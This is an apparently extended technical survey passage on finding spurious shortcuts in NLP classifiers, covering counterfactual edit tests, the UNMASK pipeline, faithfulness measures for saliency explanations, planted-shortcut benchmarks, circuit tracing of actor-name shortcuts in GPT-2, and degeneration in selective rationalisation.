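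That balance is very unlikely in practice. If reviewers use "not" only 10% of the time, 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, even when the reviews are collected properly. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree, so finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task.

The two sides have partly different aims. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for someone who just wants accurate sentiment labels. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful to a developer who wants a classifier that works on new data. For that purpose, words with high *z* are candidates, and someone still has to decide which are spurious.

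### Sorting genuine words from spurious ones

Wang and Culotta automate part of that decision. They train a simple classifier on word counts and take the few hundred words it weights most heavily. For each sentence containing one of these words, they search the dataset for the most similar context that has a different word in its place. If the original word is genuine, the label should often change between the two sentences.

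The phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. A sentence about the direction of Spielberg matches one about the direction of someone called Kevin, and both are positive. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word *w* is the average difference over the *N* sentences that contain it:

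τ = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₛ − *y*ₛ\*)

where *y*ₛ is the label of the original sentence and *y*ₛ\* is the label of its match. The "refreshing" pair contributes 2 to the sum and the "Spielberg" pair contributes 0.

Good matches do not always exist, so the estimate can be badly off. Wang and Culotta therefore combine it with other measures, such as how similar the matched contexts are, and train a second classifier on 200 to 300 words that people have labelled as genuine or spurious. On four datasets of reviews and online comments, its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. This is the probability that it rates a random genuine word as more likely to be genuine than a random spurious word, so 0.5 would be chance. It worked nearly as well on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The classifier is accurate enough to choose which words a person should check first, but a person still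 needs to check them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by editing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the director's name in a film review, so the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the correct label, so the prediction should change too. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises are a sensitivity test.

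An edit can also move a cue instead of removing it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue elsewhere in the record of the agent's steps and leaves the error in place. If the model's answer changes, the cue must be the reason. The model's accuracy matters too, because moving the cue can make the model answer wrongly without making it choose the cue's new location.

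Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that an invariance test suits only some shortcuts. It works for "Spielberg", which has no bearing on whether a review is positive. But when the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", deleting "not" changes the correct label. A good model should then change its prediction too, so the change is not evidence of a shortcut.

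They describe the difference using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. Both are low for "Spielberg". For "not" and the contradiction label, necessity is high but sufficiency is low. A model with a negation shortcut treats "not" as sufficient, so testing it on examples that all contain "not" but have different labels can expose the shortcut.

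Such examples inevitably differ in other ways too, which can change the result a lot. Joshi and colleagues tested models for the word-overlap shortcut on two sets of pairs with high overlap but no entailment, one from HANS and the other from MNLI's held-out data.

| Model | Accuracy on the HANS pairs (%) | Accuracy on the MNLI pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa, large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

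The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as sentences beginning with "Probably", so some errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the shortcut. The MNLI pairs may be too easy because they can contain other clues that the model learned in training. A single test set of this kind is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut.

### An automated search

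All these methods require someone to suspect a particular feature, or at least to decide that features are single words. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates both the search for candidate features and the tests. It has three main steps before any attempt to fix the model.

**Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o, a large language model, reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes surface patterns that recur in the examples but should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance by checking whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model checks that the code matches the description. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after this check and the removal of near-duplicates.

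To test for correlation, the program runs each pattern on all 5,000 examples and compares the results with the labels. A pattern must have a statistically significant association with a label in 70% of the data, after a correction for the number of tests, and again in the 30% held back. The odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, must be at least 1.5 in both parts. The program then discards patterns found in nearly all examples of a label or that predict it poorly, and keeps the ten with the best combined score.

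To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, the program first looks at training examples that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent, it may be relying on the pattern. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second language model labels the new text without seeing the original label. If the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as one the classifier uses.

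A complete run on MNLI costs about $10. The ten patterns it selected include the well-known shortcuts of word overlap and negation.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples with the pattern (%) | Average drop for BERT after editing (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5 | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
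| Words in common exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7 | 13.2 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2 | 11.4 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1 | 11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4 | 8.6 | BERT and RoBERTa |
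| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6 | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0 | 6.7 | BERT |
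| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The results were the same for three separately trained copies of each model. They show that a strong correlation in the data does not reliably predict what a model uses. RoBERTa relied on simple negation, which had an odds ratio of 2.86, but not on the pattern with an odds ratio of 8.05.

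The evidence is too thin to show whether either model uses the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01. The pattern failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither uses it. But the test had only 27 edited pairs, and they estimate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than its drop for two patterns that passed. The odds ratio is also uncertain, because the pattern is so rare that only about six examples in the held-back data contain it, five of them contradictions.

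### What the edits change

One published edit shows how hard it is to change a single feature. The original hypothesis claims that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal can be pagodas, since "no one" there is familiar with the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is unknown, and it also removed two uses of "all" from the premise. The pair is still a contradiction, but the edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, so a drop in the model's probability could be due to any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

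The edited hypothesis is also still negative, because it contains "cannot", which isn't on the pattern's list of negation words. The test therefore measures whether the model depends on particular words, and a model with a broader negation shortcut might pass it.

Edits can also change the correct label by accident. One person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 did not change the correct label. Most of the errors were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

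The test can confirm that a model uses a feature, but not that the feature is spurious. On CivilComments, all ten selected patterns passed for both models when the edits removed co-occurring patterns together. Six of them contain identity terms, such as words for religions or ethnic groups, and relying on those is clearly a shortcut. The largest effect, a drop of 67 points for BERT, was for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words are good evidence that a comment is toxic, and a classifier would be worse if it ignored them, so someone has to read the list and remove patterns like these from it.

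UNMASK's patterns still cover more than word counts do. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words in the same dataset by how strongly each was associated with a label, and the top ten were all insults. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotators had marked, missing only male and female.

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the selected patterns were lists of sentiment words such as "terrible" and "superb". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and BERT did not depend on any of them. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

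Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because sentiment words are part of what determines the label. It shows that BERT did not need those particular words, though BERT may still use them. A negative review has to stay negative after the edit, so it must still express the criticism in some other way, which a good classifier will recognise. The result comes from a single training run.

### Preference data and patterns that code cannot express

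The first two steps need only a dataset, so they also work without a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them on RewardBench2, a collection of responses to prompts for evaluating reward models, which score responses according to what people would prefer. Each response's label is "chosen" or "rejected".

| Part of RewardBench2 | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
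| Safety | A refusal, when the prompt involves personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |

A reward model could do well on the maths questions by favouring that opening phrase without checking the answer. This part of the study tested no reward models, so it is unknown whether any do this. Some of the patterns may also not be spurious. For example, the chosen responses tend to refuse to give out personal information, which is often the right thing to do.

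In the part that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns had a significant association. The data may contain no shortcuts, or only shortcuts that a line of code cannot detect. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and writing style among the shortcuts that their method cannot find. For example, a classifier might learn that complaints in a formal tone usually come from one group of customers, and no list of words or length threshold would capture that tone.

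A developer can look for suspicious texts without first naming a pattern. In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) score each text by how distinctive its words are and where they appear, then compare it with texts that have a different label. They consider the highest-scoring texts most likely to teach a model a shortcut. The score can pick up combinations that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't identify the shortcut, and a text may score highly because its genuine content is different. It also misses differences in tone that don't affect the words or their positions.

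## Checking whether an explanation shows what the model used

Counterfactual edits can test whether a model uses a feature, but someone has to suspect the feature first. Explanations of individual predictions can suggest which features to test. For example, a developer might test "Spielberg" if explanations repeatedly list it among the words that most influenced a film-review classifier. This works only if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model did. Most come from a separate calculation that developers run after training, and its result may not match.

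### How explanation methods score words

These post-hoc methods, also called saliency methods, score each token by how much it mattered to a prediction. The highest-scoring tokens serve as the rationale.

A network represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each number changed slightly, which gives another vector, the gradient. To get one score per token, a developer can take the gradient's length, average its components, or multiply it by the token's own vector ("gradient times input"). A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one, which helps when the output has levelled off at the real input and the gradient there is close to zero.

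Perturbation methods hide words and record how the output changes. The best known, LIME, hides random subsets of the words, often a thousand times or more, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words left visible. Each word's score is its weight in the linear model.

Attention scores take almost no extra work to obtain. Models such as BERT contain attention heads, which update each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens' vectors. A developer can use those weights as scores. However, these vectors already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on a token doesn't show that the word itself mattered.

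Different methods for scoring how much each token mattered can contradict each other. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four of them to one BERT prediction about a film review. The token "eastwood" scored highest by gradient length, lowest by both gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model was using the name as a shortcut could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

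### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

One way to check a rationale is to delete text and see how the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, defined the two standard measures. Let *m*(*x*)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label *j* for the text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

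comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r*)ⱼ

Deleting a faithful rationale should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only that rationale should lower the probability very little, so sufficiency should be low, although its name suggests the opposite.

Suppose a classifier gives a beer review a 0.90 probability of a positive smell score, and an explanation method marks the passage about smell. Removing that passage lowers the probability to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Keeping only that passage lowers it to 0.55, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The model is almost as confident without the marked text and close to undecided with only that text. It therefore did not rely on the marked text, even though a person would have marked the same passage.

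Low comprehensiveness alone would have been weaker evidence. If the smell passage by itself had given 0.88, sufficiency would have been 0.02, which is a good score, and comprehensiveness would probably have been low because the review contains the same evidence elsewhere. This must happen often in beer reviews, where the palate comments and the overall verdict also predict the smell score.

Both measures depend on how much text is deleted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results of deleting or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies a newer variant to hate speech detection, which perturbs tokens according to their scores instead of deleting a fixed share. Random scores provide a baseline, because deleting any text may change a prediction. The results for film reviews were as follows.

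| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the tokens people marked have the highest scores. It ranks the three methods in the opposite order to comprehensiveness, so the method whose highlights best match the human ones has the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME leads on comprehensiveness partly because the method and the measure both work by hiding words and recording the change. On a version of SNLI with human rationales, attention had a worse sufficiency score (0.583) than random scores did (0.487).

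Measures of faithfulness can also conflict. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that do best on one measure, the share of tokens one must delete to flip the prediction, may do worst on another, sufficiency.

### Whether a text with holes is a fair test

A more basic objection is that a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the cause could be the lost evidence or the unusual form of the text.

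Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual form of the objection is too weak. They point out that, for any one trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. Their concern is that training never taught the model how to handle such inputs, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

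One example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data, so every explanation depends on the model's arbitrary response to that token. If that response is 90% positive, comprehensiveness (the drop in the predicted label's probability after masking) is 0.05 for a positive word the model rated 95% positive, but 0.85 for a negative word it rated 95% negative. Training the model again from a different random start might make the positive words look important instead.

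One remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible words and average the predictions. Another, ROAR, deletes the top-ranked features from the training data as well and trains a new model, whose accuracy should fall if those features mattered. But ROAR can only evaluate a large set of explanations at once, and the new model may work differently from the original. A third remedy, EVAL-X, has a similar weakness because it evaluates explanations with a separate model trained on incomplete inputs.

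Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier itself on incomplete texts. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label but only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This made the models much less sensitive to deletions and lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and adds a statistical test of whether a masked text is in-distribution for the model.

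This is a good solution for a developer who can choose how to train the classifier. It helps less with an existing classifier, because retraining produces a different model that may use different features. Training on random fragments could also encourage shortcuts, because a fragment of a beer review keeps the review's smell label even if it contains only comments about palate.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

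Another way to judge explanation methods is to build a model whose shortcut is known and see which methods find it. Bastings and colleagues did this with film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the examples, inserted made-up tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled the copies according to those tokens. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger.

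They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token gives the label. In the second, a token gives the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens always appear together and their order gives the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that it did not indicate the label by itself.

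Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test texts whose labels followed the planted rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the other words didn't help, and the models trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first, for single-token shortcuts, or in the top two, for the others. The table shows the results for IMDB, including those for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time.

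| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
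| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best in every case. Gradient length was excellent for BERT, but in the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. A method's success on single-token shortcuts was also a poor predictor of its success on harder ones.

Small technical choices strongly affected the results. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length ruined them, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. For BERT, integrated gradients found 99% of the single tokens when the blank input consisted of mask tokens, but 28% with padding tokens (the filler that brings texts to equal length).

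Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word-based shortcuts in BERT. Developers using other models would be wise to repeat the test before trusting any method. The results come from one training run per model, and the planted tokens predicted the label perfectly, which real shortcuts rarely do.

The test also works only for shortcuts that consist of particular words. If a model predicts entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, even a perfectly faithful method might highlight "doctor", "paid" and "actor", and a reader would see nothing wrong.

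### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation using images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They then compared models that relied on the planted signal with models that did not.

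They tested three types of explanation. Heatmaps score each pixel, much as saliency methods score words. Concept activation measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

The heatmaps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they also gave false alarms. On hand X-rays, heatmaps from a model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag, where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from a model that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

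Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for models that relied on a planted signal was 4. With an explanation but no warning about possible spurious signals, it was 3 for all three types, so people were less confident but didn't clearly reject the models.

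Among people who had received a warning, only those using concept activation rejected the faulty models, giving them a median rating of 2. Those using heatmaps gave faulty models a median of 3 and sound ones 4, and those using training-point ranking gave both a median of 3. So even concept activation worked only when people knew what to test for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But such evaluations compare explanations from models with and without the shortcut, and a developer with one suspect model has no clean model to compare it with.

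Text may be easier to check when the highlighted word is obviously out of place, such as a name, but probably not when it looks like reasonable evidence, as the overall verdict does in the beer review.

### Following an actor's name through the network

Saliency scores suggest which words mattered but not how the model used them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a planted shortcut through the network in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews in which they could replace one actor's name with another. For each model they chose a "good" actor, who appeared in extra positive training reviews, and a "bad" actor, who appeared in extra negative ones. One pair was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler.

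They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. The planted names appeared in only about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, but they still changed the model's behaviour. The table gives its accuracy on the same test reviews with different names, averaged over four pairs of actors.

| Test reviews | Good actor (%) | Original actor (%) | Bad actor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
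| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of the network responsible for the shortcut. They ran the model on a review containing the bad actor, then again with a random name in its place, and stored the internal values from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing the output of one component with its stored value. If this greatly changed the balance between the two labels, the component was part of the shortcut.

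The most important components were a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in the final layer. Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, retrieves information associated with the name. The label heads then take that information from the name's position and use it to favour one label at the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction.

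Although the heads are late in the network, they pass on information from early in the text, at the name "Adam Sandler", where the model has in effect begun to select a label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so this information cannot reflect any later words, including the reviewer's opinion of the film.

This pathway accounts for much, but not all, of the effect. In one model, accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the bad actor's name. Keeping the random name but copying in the bad actor's values along this pathway alone lowered accuracy to 72.1%, which is 57% of the full drop. For negative reviews, where the bad actor's name raises accuracy, the pathway reproduced 69% of the rise.

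Eshuijs and colleagues turned the finding into an explanation method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads *H* whose output strongly favours one of the labels, then gives each token *i* the score

HTA(*i*) = Σ *A*ᵢ · *D*ᵢ, summed over the heads in *H*

where *A*ᵢ is the attention that the head pays to token *i* from the end of the text, and *D*ᵢ is how strongly the information it would pick up there favours one label over the other. For example, if a head pays 0.6 of its attention to "Sandler" and the information there favours the negative label by 2.0, it contributes 1.2 to the token's score. A token with the same attention but no information about the label would score zero, which makes HTA more informative than attention alone.

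HTA and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold between them. It also needs only one run of the model per text, whereas LIME needs a thousand or more. The comparison did not include gradient length, the best method for BERT in the earlier test.

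The label heads also offered a way to weaken the shortcut. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched them off, accuracy changed as follows.

| Test reviews | Heads on (%) | Heads off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original actor | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive, bad actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative, original actor | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative, good actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The average drop caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, and results on reviews with their original actors barely changed. This is strong evidence that the model used those heads for the shortcut and could classify ordinary reviews without them.

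Natural shortcuts may be harder to isolate than planted ones. When the planted names were rarer in the training data, their effect was spread over more components, and at the lowest frequencies the main head responded the same way to planted and random names. HTA could also mislead when a model uses no shortcut, because the model may combine information from the whole sentence at the final full stop, which HTA would then mark as the important token.

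### Internal tests that credit a model with unused features

Many researchers search a network for features, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as a name or a topic. Finding one does not show that the model uses it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in GPT-2 that responded strongly to particular names in a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name, but with fifteen removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of the prompts.

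Researchers therefore often look for stronger evidence, using a framework called causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with an intermediate step such as "identify the topic". They then run the network on one input, copy the part of its internal state that they think represents that step, and insert it while the network processes another input. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The relevant part rarely corresponds to individual neurons, so they usually train a mathematical transformation to find it.

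Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a network can pass this test for a feature it does not use. All it takes is one direction in the internal state that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The trained transformation can connect the two, even if the network itself never does. In their proof, the swap has the form

*h*ₙₑᵥ = *h* + [*r* · (*h*′ − *h*)] *w*

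where *h* is the current input's internal state and *h*′ the other input's. The vector *r* reads off the difference between the inputs, and *w* determines which way the swap pushes the state.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, one for topic (1 for entertainment, −1 for food) and one for sentiment, and the output depends only on sentiment. A positive sentence about a concert has the state (1, 2), and a positive sentence about breakfast has (−1, 2). With *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 3), inserting the "topic" of the breakfast sentence into the concert sentence gives (1, 2) − 2 × (1, 3) = (−1, −4). The predicted sentiment becomes negative because the transformation also changes the sentiment coordinate, which could make it look as if topic controls sentiment.

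Sutter and colleagues produced this result in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a transformation that linked entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative, using sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". On sentences with new words, swapping the topic made the intended label an average of 37 times more probable relative to the other label. A developer who relied on this test could conclude that a sound sentiment classifier had a topic shortcut.

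The claim that the model does not normally use topic here is an assumption about how a competent model works. Sutter and colleagues have more direct evidence from an addition task. They found a two-dimensional part of the same model's internal state that appeared to represent carrying a one, since swapping it changed the answer by ten as expected. But removing that part lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also train the transformation to change the answer by any number from one to nine, which has nothing to do with carrying.

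These results used a slightly more flexible transformation than the standard kind. The standard kind was much less successful in the same tests, but Sutter and colleagues prove that it can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

The evidence about actors' names is less open to this objection because Eshuijs and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole components and did not train a transformation that could create a connection. Switching off the heads also removed most of the shortcut's effect. But switching off a component is less informative when accuracy doesn't change, because other parts of the network can sometimes compensate for its loss.

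## Training a classifier to select the text it predicts from

Post-hoc methods try to identify what a trained classifier based its predictions on. Selective rationalisation instead builds the classifier so that it can predict only from the text it selects as its rationale. Most versions follow the design of Lei and colleagues.

### How the two networks work

The classifier consists of two networks. The generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. It then draws a mask, a list of ones and zeros in which *z*ₜ = 1 means word *t* is selected. The predictor receives only the selected words, with the rest blanked out, and predicts the label. For example, if the review is "nice amber color but it smells of wet cardboard" and the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, the predictor receives "smells of wet cardboard".

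Nobody marks the right words for the generator. Both networks learn from the labels alone, by minimising

cost = prediction error + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The middle term is the sparsity penalty, which counts the selected words. The last term is the continuity penalty, which counts the switches between selected and unselected words and so favours whole phrases. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The mask above selects four words with one switch. Selecting "nice", "color", "smells" and "cardboard" would also use four words but with six switches. With both constants at 0.01, the penalties total 0.05 for the phrase and 0.10 for the scattered words. Many later methods instead penalise the difference between the share of words selected and a target share, so that a developer can ask for, say, 10% of the text.

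Training the generator is difficult because each word is either in or out. A tiny change to the generator's weights usually leaves the mask as it was, so the ordinary gradient gives no guidance. Lei and colleagues therefore minimise the expected cost over all the masks the generator might draw. The gradient of that expectation with respect to the generator's weights θ is

E[cost(*z*) · ∂ log *p*(*z* | *x*)/∂θ]

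where *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability of drawing mask *z* for text *x*. In practice, they draw a few masks, measure the cost of each, and push down each mask's probability in proportion to its cost. If two masks are equally likely and cost 0.2 and 0.8, the push against the expensive one is four times as strong, so the cheap one becomes more likely.

Gradient estimates from a few samples are noisy, so many later methods use Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each word's score and replaces the yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation during training. The gradient can then pass from the predictor's error back through the mask. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that another smooth replacement for sampling improved on the original results.

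In the original experiments on beer reviews, Lei and colleagues' generator already selected relevant text well. It chose 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate, and 96%, 95% and 80% of its chosen words, respectively, were in sentences about the right aspect. For a model that chose words by attention, the figures were 81%, 88% and 65%.

### What the design guarantees

The predictor receives only the words that the generator selects. If the generator leaves out the palate passage of a beer review, that passage cannot affect the predictor's calculation. Post-hoc methods do not guarantee this. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the design ensures the selected words were responsible for the classification.

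The generator reads the whole text, so its choice of words can itself encode the label. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give an example in which the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every label right by checking which end the word came from. The rationale is as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but it does not explain why the text is positive or negative.

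Yu and colleagues call this *degeneration*. A degenerate rationale is faithful to the predictor, which did use that one word, but not to the classifier as a whole, because the generator had in effect already determined the label using words that the reader never sees. Deleting everything except the rationale would not expose the problem, since the classifier already does that.

Two-way labels make degeneration easier because the generator can transmit them with a single yes-or-no signal. Lei and colleagues predicted numerical scores, which give the generator more detailed feedback. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt that method, 90.1% of the words it selected were in the right sentences when it predicted numerical scores, compared with 86.1% when it predicted positive and negative labels.

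### How a code can arise from clean data

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the generator selected only a full stop from a beer review. The review describes the beer as "murky, semi-opaque honey" with a low head, and its appearance label is positive. The predictor correctly predicted positive from the full stop. Liu and colleagues chose the example to be striking, but it shows that the dataset need not contain a shortcut, because punctuation can be unrelated to the label in the reviews and still predict it in the text that the generator selects.

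Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and all contain both full stops and commas. The generator starts with random weights and happens to select a full stop in 300 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones, and a comma in the others. In the full dataset, a full stop reveals nothing:

P(*Y* = positive | full stop) = 0.5

Among the selected texts it does:

P(*Y* = positive | *Z* = full stop, *g*) = 300/500 = 0.6

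Here *Z* is the selected text and *g* is the generator. The predictor learns to treat full stops as weak evidence of a positive review. The generator can then lower the loss by selecting full stops from more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones. This makes the full stop a better clue, so the 0.6 can rise towards 1 without any change in the reviews.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to an approximation in earlier work. Selective rationalisation normally follows the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, under which the selected text *Z* should be the text that best predicts the label *Y*. This criterion depends on P(*Y* | *Z*), the relation between text and label in the data. Training can only measure P(*Y* | *Z*, *g*), the relation after a particular generator *g* has chosen the text. The two can differ even if *Y* and *Z* are independent in the data.

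It can also be hard to train the model out of using a code once the predictor relies on it. If the generator switches from the full stop to the reviewer's description of the beer, the predictor's error may rise because it has never seen such text, and training then pushes the generator back to the full stop. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) calls this interlocking and expresses it mathematically: when each generator is paired with its best predictor, the loss is a concave function of the generator.

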